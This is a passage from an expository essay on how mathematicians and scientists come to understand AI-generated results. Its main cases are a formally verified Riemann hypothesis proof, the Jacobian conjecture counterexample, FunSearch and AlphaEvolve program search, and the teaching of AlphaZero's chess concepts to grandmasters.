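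That result covers all possible texts, including ones built to be difficult, so little follows from it about how hard it is to compare one paper with one library. When the researchers asked an OpenAI chatbot about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it found each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Models are less dependable when nobody points them to a suspect line. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a reader from the Lean community, examined one book in which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and he could not find a statement without a fatal error.

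### Whether an unread proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can grasp and share, and they fault Alpöge's release on this ground. Historically, proving a theorem meant understanding the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then build on. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since each reader could in principle check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede doubt that formal proof deserves its reputation as the gold standard, and suggest that the flood of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

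The usual reply is that the certificate settles whether the theorem is true, and understanding can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which certified the proof, take this view and look forward to work that explains its new ideas. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose coverage Torres summarises, expected mathematicians to accept the result before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check available, but added that 17 million lines of code would not satisfy mathematicians. Some have already begun to shorten the proof and write it up.

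The reply seems right on the narrower question of whether we can know that the theorem is true. A sceptic can repeat the checks, because Sutherland has published the exported proof with instructions for running them on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory. The sceptic then relies on a program, which can fail, but so can the attention of someone reading a long written proof. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to look for errors and reported problems to Vakil.

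De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what mathematicians lose if they stop at the certificate. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the certificate is enough to remove that condition. But it gives very little help to a number theorist who hopes to use the same method on another problem. Bastounis and his colleagues similarly argue that people cared about the hypothesis largely because they expected the techniques in its proof to be useful elsewhere. They quote a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

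Whether to call the argument a "proof" before anyone understands it is partly a choice of vocabulary. Either way, the hypothesis is true and people do not yet know why.

### Checking needs a specification

All of this was possible because someone could write down exactly what the Riemann proof had to prove. The formal statement covers infinitely many points, and the check covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do.

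Even an exact specification may not describe what people wanted. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem concerns a fluid under an outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the theorem seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. A proof checker could not have determined whether the theorem addressed the problem people meant.

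Proofs about software have the same limit. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) presents a data-compression library with a formal proof that, for every input under a gigabyte or so, compressing and then decompressing returns exactly the original. Yet 105 million automated trials with odd inputs found a bug in the Lean software that the library runs on, and another in a companion program that the proof didn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that the library makes files smaller. Two programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy it, so someone still has to measure the compressed files.

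A chip's specification is a list of quantities, such as output power across a band of frequencies, and engineers check a chip against it by measuring samples. The measurements show only how those samples behaved under the test conditions. Thompson's tone detector faltered a few degrees outside the temperatures it had evolved in. The list can also be incomplete, as when Chenna and Hashemi's formula for a power combiner left out isolation. But engineers know from long experience that isolation matters, so they checked it anyway.

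A plan or a policy is much harder to check. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan that shortens waits in its emergency department without making care worse. The hospital can define and measure waiting times. A program can check that the plan keeps to the budget and staffing rules, and can simulate the queue. But "without making care worse" covers missed diagnoses, exhausted nurses, patients who give up and go home, and harms nobody has thought to list. A plan could therefore pass every written test and still discourage frail patients from coming in.

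The hospital could try the plan, but a trial takes months, and the patients who stayed away would not appear in the hospital's records. The manager who has to approve the plan therefore needs to know how it would shorten the queue. If the queue would be shorter because fewer frail people would come, the manager can reject the plan, even though no written requirement ruled that out.

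## Rewriting machine results so that people can understand them

A computer can establish that a theorem is true before anyone knows why, and mathematicians can then look for the reason. They did this in July 2026 for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. A patient reader can check the counterexample by hand, so nobody needed a proof assistant to believe it. But it looked like an extraordinary accident, and mathematicians took days to work out most of the reason it was possible.

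### Three formulas and three points

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* at a point measures how much the map stretches volumes near that point. If the determinant is not zero, different inputs close to the point give different outputs, so the map can be reversed there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

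On 19 July Levent Alpöge announced that this is false, in the casual post on X that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. He had found a counterexample with the model Claude Fable 5. With $u$ as shorthand for $1+xy$, it sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to the point with coordinates

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2,\\
F_2 &= y + 3x\,\bigl(u^2 z + (3u+1)\,y^2\bigr),\\
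F_3 &= x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2z).
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere. Yet three different points have the same image:

$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14) = F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac14,0,0).$$

The first point is easy, because when $x$ and $y$ are zero the formulas reduce to $(z, 0, 0)$. At the second, $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $u$ and $3u+1$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and

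$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= -\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,\\
F_2 &= -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0,\\
F_3 &= 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of $x$ and $y$. Changing both signs leaves $F_1$ unchanged and reverses the signs of $F_2$ and $F_3$, which are already zero. No map can undo $F$, because it would have to send $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$ back to three different points. Within two days, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

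The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the map looked like a "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. The map has degree 7, so its determinant could have degree up to $3 \times 6 = 18$. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has $\binom{21}{3} = 1330$ coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero, which makes 1,329 conditions (Tao's post gives 1,299 by mistake). A polynomial of degree 7 has 120 coefficients, so the three that make up the map give a searcher only 360 numbers to adjust.

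A symmetry explains much of this miracle. If $x$ is multiplied by $\lambda$, $y$ divided by $\lambda$ and $z$ divided by $\lambda^2$, each of the three outputs is only multiplied by a power of $\lambda$. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen combine this symmetry with two simple conditions on the form of the polynomials and show that only 16 terms can appear in the map. The symmetry also rules out nearly every term of the determinant, leaving at most 18 conditions on those 16 coefficients. There are still more conditions than unknowns, but the problem is far smaller than the first count suggests. However, the three authors took their two conditions on form from the finished map, and they do not explain the values of the coefficients.

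### Splitting a cubic

Tao's explanation starts from ordinary multiplication. Take a linear polynomial $L = as + bt$ and a quadratic polynomial $Q = cs^2 + dst + et^2$. Their product is the cubic

$$LQ = ac\,s^3 + (ad+bc)\,s^2t + (ae+bd)\,st^2 + be\,t^3.$$

A typical cubic has three different linear factors. Any of them can be $L$, with the product of the other two as $Q$, so three pairs $(L, Q)$ give the same cubic. Multiplication is therefore a polynomial map that sends three different inputs to the same output.

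To get a counterexample from it, Tao has to make the map reversible nearby and cut five input numbers down to three. He imposes two equations:

$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1.$$

The left side of the first equation is the *resultant*, which is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ share a root. Setting it to 1 keeps the root of $L$ apart from the roots of $Q$. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, and it is still clear which one belonged to $L$. The equation also rules out doubling $L$ and halving $Q$, which would give a different pair with the same product. The second equation fixes one coefficient of the cubic, leaving the other three as the output.

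In Tao's coordinates, the three points of the counterexample are the three ways of splitting a single cubic, $s^2t - \tfrac14t^3 = t\,(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t)$:

| Point $(x,y,z)$ | $L$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0,\,-\tfrac14)$ | $t$ | $(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
| $(1,\,-\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $s-\tfrac12t$ | $t\,(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
| $(-1,\,\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-(s+\tfrac12t)$ | $-t\,(s-\tfrac12t)$ |

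The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, but the pairs that satisfy both equations form a three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. The last step is to show that the two are the same up to a polynomial change of coordinates. If $a$ is not zero, the equations give $d$ and $e$ in terms of $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $a$ is zero, they become $b^2c = 1$ and $bc = 1$, which force $b = c = 1$ and leave $d$ and $e$ free. Each value of $a$ therefore gives a plane, and Tao calculates that the planes fit together into ordinary space.

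Tao can verify this step but not fully explain it. Up to symmetry, he could have used three kinds of equation, and only the kind that includes $ad+bc=1$ works. Each kind corresponds to an object with three roots, and in the one that works, exactly two of the roots coincide. Tao writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. He also says that he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several of the calculations.

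*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) develops David Speyer's more visual account, which uses the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, three tangents pass through a typical point. The account uses a map that takes a point on the curve and a distance along its tangent, and returns the point reached. This map sends three inputs to each typical output, but its determinant is zero on the curve itself, where tangents merge. Adding a third variable and changing coordinates cancels the factor that vanishes, and inputs that would have merged run off to infinity instead.

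Finding the tangents through a given point means solving a cubic equation, so the number three has the same source in both accounts. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) described the example simply as cubics with one simple root marked.

### The Riemann proof in fewer words

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to understand than three formulas. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the original 175,000 or so files of Lean code contained any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including much established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. The volunteers deleted everything that the theorems never used, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

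Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 written pages a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude released a complete rewrite, which proves the same theorems and passes the same checks. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000, with a guide and explanatory notes. Deleting code had achieved little, so nearly all of the reduction in length must have come from rearranging the argument.

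Meanwhile, Michael Rubinstein had been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and that bound from thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so a reader can follow how the conclusion depends on them but has to rely on the Lean code to verify that they are true.

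A fuller account soon followed. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, follows Sernau's arrangement for about 700 pages and relies only on published mathematics, without using the Lean code. The introduction makes the strategy fairly easy to state. Let $\mathcal{R}$ measure, on a suitable scale, how far a weighted count of primes up to $x$ exceeds its expected value. A zero off the line would make this excess too large again and again as $x$ grows, so it is enough to bound $\mathcal{R}$ from above. The proof estimates one volume-like quantity both from above and from below, and comparing the two estimates gives

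$$D(A-3L) \le n(A - m\mathcal{R} + L) + 2DI_0.$$

Here $A$ is a main term common to both estimates, $L$ and $I_0$ are error terms, and $n$ and $D$ are two almost equal dimensions, with $n$ no larger than $D$. Rearranging the inequality removes $A$ and leaves

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{4L + 2I_0}{m}.$$

In the proof, $m$ is the length of a chain of constructions, set to about $\sqrt{x}$ steps. The $\tfrac12$ in the Riemann hypothesis comes from dividing by $\sqrt{x}$.

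A reader who has got this far understands part of the proof, but very little of why the two estimates hold. Liu gets from the inequality to the zeros in only about seven pages, after about 600 pages of earlier work. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, also places the difficulty in the estimate. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation but states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound at its centre.

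Few people can easily fill this gap, because the proof draws on so many subjects. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five formal proofs by sorting their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered twelve fields, more than any of the others, and in 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two came from different fields. These figures are rough because the sorting was automatic and based on the names of files and results.

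As with the paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Lean check does not cover Liu's text, so mathematicians have to read it to know whether its argument is right.

### From a proof to a textbook

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a public lecture, divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes an exposition that others can read. Other mathematicians then digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalisation, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

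AI has accelerated generation and verification the most. Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can write up, referee and absorb them. In his scheme, the Jacobian counterexample reached the fourth stage within weeks. The Riemann proof went through the first two stages almost at once and has been in the third since.

AI systems already help with exposition, though Tao finds their record mixed. Their spelling and grammar are almost flawless, but they often dwell on trivial points and rush past or even obscure the most interesting and novel ones. They also tend to leave out how a result relates to earlier work and the overview a reader needs to judge whether the argument is worth reading.

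Tao also warns that a proof can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, the parts that gave them trouble usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. A polished machine text can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so it is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He writes that he came to understand how Bourgain thought by fighting through such papers.

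This is one very experienced reader's judgement, and Tao reports no test of it. AI systems might also restore some of the missing signals. For example, the log of a proof search could show which step took the most attempts, though a step that is hard for a machine may be easy for a person.

Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it. Alpöge's release of code alone does not meet that standard. But other mathematicians have begun to lecture on the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a packed talk in Cambridge.

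### How a proof works and how someone found it

A talk can explain a proof clearly without saying how anyone found it. In August 2026, Anthropic published both an explanation of the proof and an account of its discovery for an earlier result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function. Claude had raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's proof has since superseded this result, but the two accounts are still useful to compare.

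The mathematical account describes a quadratic form, an expression that can take positive and negative values. Zeros on the line contribute to its positive part and zeros off the line to its negative part. An inequality then uses averages that number theorists can compute to limit the form's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it is not zero. A standard fact of this type shows how to count signs using averages. If some numbers have a positive sum $S$ and their squares add up to $T$, at least $S^2/T$ of them are positive. Anyone with the training can check such an argument without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it.

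According to the account of the discovery, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Most of his messages just encouraged it to continue.

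None of this explains why the inequality holds, and the proof could not show that encouragement mattered. Anthropic writes that encouragement "seems to have helped" Claude overcome its initial scepticism, but the post describes no comparison run without it. The company also released transcripts and Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result. Readers can compare the explanation with the transcripts, which record what Claude wrote and ran but not the computation inside the model that produced each idea.

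Mathematicians can explain well why the map in the Jacobian counterexample works, but they can say little about how Claude arrived at it. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. In September, Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that it was still not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map.

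### Signs that an explanation is a real one

A good explanation usually makes an argument shorter. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length once it can cite a shared library of known ideas. Naming a recurring pattern also shortens a proof, and a machine's proof may be unreadable partly because the machine never introduces such names. Zador similarly thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads.

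Length alone can be a misleading guide to how easy a result is to understand. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, because code written to be as short as possible is not easy to follow. Tao's account of the Jacobian map is also far longer than the map, but it replaces more than a thousand apparent coincidences with a few ideas and one calculation that still lacks a good explanation. That reduction is a better measure of what the account achieves than its word count.

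Readers who understand an object should also be able to rebuild it. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, tried to do this without AI. He starts from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be factorised. Alpöge's map has the component $F_3 = x(2-3xy-x^2z)$, so it has no polynomial inverse. Van den Essen therefore looks for a map with the similar third component $x+x^2y+x^3z$ and makes the other two linear in $z$. He then works through the determinant one power of $z$ at a time, taking the simplest option at each choice. The last unknown number, $\lambda$, must satisfy $9\lambda^2+12\lambda+4=0$, so $\lambda=-\tfrac23$. The resulting map has determinant $-\tfrac19$, and rescaling the coordinates turns it into Alpöge's.

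This derivation needs little more than calculus and patience. However, van den Essen already knew the answer, and he started from a former student's remark about the third component of Alpöge's map. His derivation shows that a person with one good hint could have found the map, but it does little to explain why three points should share an image. Someone who starts from Tao's multiplication expects the three points before calculating anything.

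An explanation that identifies the real cause should also lead to new examples. Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples one day after Alpöge's announcement. Gao extends the picture of tangent lines to higher dimensions and constructs five explicit maps, one of which sends twelve points to the same point. Anyone can get a counterexample in four dimensions by adding a variable to the old map and leaving it unchanged, so Gao proves that several of the new maps do not arise in this way. The explanation does not settle the conjecture for two variables, which remains open, since all the known counterexamples have at least three.

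The Riemann proof has started to pass this last test. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's release, Liu and the company Axiom separately posted proofs that extend the result to the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. Both proofs use the same central strategy but carry it out differently. However, an extension is weaker evidence that a person understands the method when AI systems do part of the work. Gao claims the main idea and framework of the Jacobian paper and credits Claude with help on the proofs and writing. Liu's acknowledgements for the 700-page account list "reasoning" among the tasks that Codex and Claude assisted with, so they do not show how much of the argument Liu could reconstruct without these systems.

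## Searching for designs in readable forms and teaching machine concepts to experts

Tao and van den Essen worked backwards from a finished map to the reasons for it. Their work might have been easier if the computer had searched for something readable, such as a short program that generates the design. This approach does not help with a system that already exists in an unreadable form, such as a chess program that plays better than any person. For such systems, researchers have tried to extract patterns from the internal activity and teach them to experts through examples.

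### How FunSearch evolves a program

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. One is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of strings of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero in every position. The addition wraps around, so 1 + 2 = 0. For two digits, the largest cap sets have four strings, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. For eight digits there are 6,561 possible strings, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

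The researchers wrote a program that builds a cap set by going through the strings in order of priority and adding each one that does not break the rule. The function that assigns the priorities was the part they wanted FunSearch to find, so they started with one that gives every string the same priority. FunSearch improves it by repeating four steps:

1. It picks two earlier functions, favouring short ones with high scores.
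2. It gives both to a language model, the worse one first, with the heading of a new function for the model to complete.
3. It runs the program with the new function and counts the strings in the resulting cap set.
4. It discards the function if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions. It periodically clears out the weaker half of these populations and restarts each one from a good function in a surviving population. The language model wrote on the order of a million functions. Most of them could be useless without doing harm, because the scoring step filters out useless functions.

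### What people learned from the programs

The best function produced a cap set of 512 eight-digit strings, 16 more than the record. Its code changed a string's priority depending on whether the second digit matched the last, the third matched the second-to-last, and the fourth matched the third-to-last. This clue to how the set was built helped Romera-Paredes and colleagues rewrite it by hand as four groups of 128 strings. One group consists of all the strings without zeros in which at least two of these three pairs match.

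This group satisfies the rule because three nonzero digits add up to zero only if they are all the same. The sums 1+1+1 and 2+2+2 wrap around to zero, but 1+1+2 and 1+2+2 do not. Three different strings without zeros therefore can't add up to zero in every position. The other groups are harder to understand. Each allows zeros in only eight or sixteen patterns of positions, and the recipe includes no explanation for those patterns. The researchers claim only "a degree of understanding".

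The researchers gained more from a related search. The size of the largest cap sets grows roughly like $C^n$, where $n$ is the length of the strings, and nobody knows the constant $C$. FunSearch found a set of 792 twelve-digit strings that can be used to build very large cap sets, which raised the proven minimum for $C$ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code handled the twelve positions as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the digits within any group left it unchanged. They then searched only among sets with this kind of symmetry, which are far fewer, so FunSearch could handle strings of up to 24 digits. This raised the minimum to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code and used what they found. The best proven maximum was 2.756, so the value of $C$ remained very uncertain.

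The 24-digit set contains 237,984 strings, while the program that generates it is a few lines long. Someone reading the list would have to guess which features of the strings matter, but someone reading the program can see which features it uses to produce the set.

Readers may still not know why a program works so well. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. On simulated data with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. Several of the evolved rules share a strategy that is easy to explain. They use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise choose one with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that no item will fill. But one of these rules also subtracts the fourth power of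 the leftover gap, and readers can't tell from the program why it uses the fourth power rather than the third.

### When the program is itself unreadable

FunSearch evolved functions of ten or twenty lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of attempts by the language model instead of millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems in two ways.

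In "search mode", AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution instead of stating one directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and the final result often comes from a chain of specialised programs. This gave "much better results" than asking for a solution directly. People cannot easily interpret the evolved programs but, as with a radio chip, they can still study the solution itself.

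In "generalizer mode", the program has to construct a solution for any size of the problem. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in a grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is a prime number and the coordinates wrap around. They scored each program on many large primes at once, so a program needed a general rule to do well. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a rule in three dimensions that gives a set of

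$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points, which is 53 of the 125 points when $p = 5$. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas like this from the programs and proved them. Another system, AlphaProof, turned one of the proofs into Lean code.

In four dimensions, the formula for the size includes leftover terms that grow like $p^{3/2}$, which is unusual for such a construction. Deep Think's proof explained them by a link to elliptic curves, a well-studied family of equations. This proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. They could also read the construction and recognise most of it, because it closely resembled one in a published paper that they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

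Georgiev and colleagues give no figure for how much performance people lose by insisting on a readable program, and the loss probably varies a lot between problems. In the search for cap sets, restricting FunSearch to symmetric sets improved the results. Simplifying also helped with Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. When the mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and some randomness, they got a better construction, which also beat the previous record.

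A program can be readable without containing a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit changed the values of constants. In the mathematics runs, the best program typically ended with 1.7 times as many numerical constants as it started with, but only 1.33 times as many lines. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. Someone comparing the middle and final versions of such a program might therefore find few new ideas.

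Pelleriti and colleagues then returned to 36 points at which a run had set a new best score, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the score. Many details of a winning program are therefore probably accidents, as they were in the two filters that Chenna and Hashemi evolved from one starting layout. (These runs lasted only 100 rounds, so longer ones might behave differently.)

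Some of the understanding in these results also came from the people who set up the search. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for two-dimensional Nikodym sets without hints, it fell well short of the best known size. When they told it that this size was possible, it eventually found several ways to reach it. They report that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both could be true if people can write down a problem quickly but need much longer to find out what the score leaves out.

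### Detectors and quantum experiments

Physicists have used both approaches, explaining finished designs and searching for readable programs. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), by Mario Krenn and colleagues, describes a search for better instruments to detect gravitational waves. These instruments send laser light along different paths and measure tiny changes in the paths' lengths. Choosing which parts to include is mostly a matter of yes-or-no decisions, which are hard to search through. The researchers converted the problem into one of adjusting continuous settings. (A mirror whose reflectivity falls to zero, for example, might as well not be there.)

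They published 50 of the designs in a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo". To understand the designs, they used interpretable representations and *pruning*, which means removing parts a design can do without, much as Thompson froze the unneeded cells in his tone detector. They connected working principles to known physics and found some ideas that no researcher had explored. They hope the zoo will inspire others to discover more, which suggests that it contains designs nobody has fully explained.

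Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever a problem has a huge space of possible designs, a clear goal and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. The pixelated radio chips seem to meet these conditions, so engineers could try pruning them too.

In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan, Krenn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on synthetic data to write readable Python programs, each of which generates the experimental set-ups for a whole class of quantum states. A single program that generates the designs for four, six and eight particles has to contain the rule they share, which people would otherwise have to work out by comparing the designs. The researchers report finding previously unknown design rules that cover infinitely many states. A program that works for every size is good evidence that there is a rule to find, but if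 it works by running a search each time, readers would learn very little from it.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not already have.

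Each layer of the network represents a chess position as a list of numbers $z$, with 16,384 numbers in the layers the researchers concentrated on. The method represents a concept as another list $v$ of the same length, which defines a direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $v \cdot z$, a measure of how strongly the concept is present in the position. Research on many other neural networks supports the method's assumption that concepts correspond to directions, but the method would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

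To find a direction, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it had considered. Let $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ be the network's activity after $t$ moves of each. They then solved

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen continuation as along the alternative. A list of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the inequality needs a margin. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the entries, makes most of them zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

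Many of the resulting directions might be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The researchers first tested whether each concept was *teachable* to another network. They found more positions that satisfied the same inequalities, trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Before this training, the early version rarely chose the later version's moves in such positions. Training on a concept's own positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

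Next they tested for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in each set of activity. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the same number of grandmasters' directions, at every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the originals. "Novel" here means only that a concept fits the activity from AlphaZero's games better, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

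Some other evidence suggests that chess networks represent positions in unfamiliar ways. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

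### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts that no other player was given. They began by solving four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

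| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but nearly half of the eleven extra correct answers came from the first player. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

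The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error is too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so chance is not an especially good explanation, but the result is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

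### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

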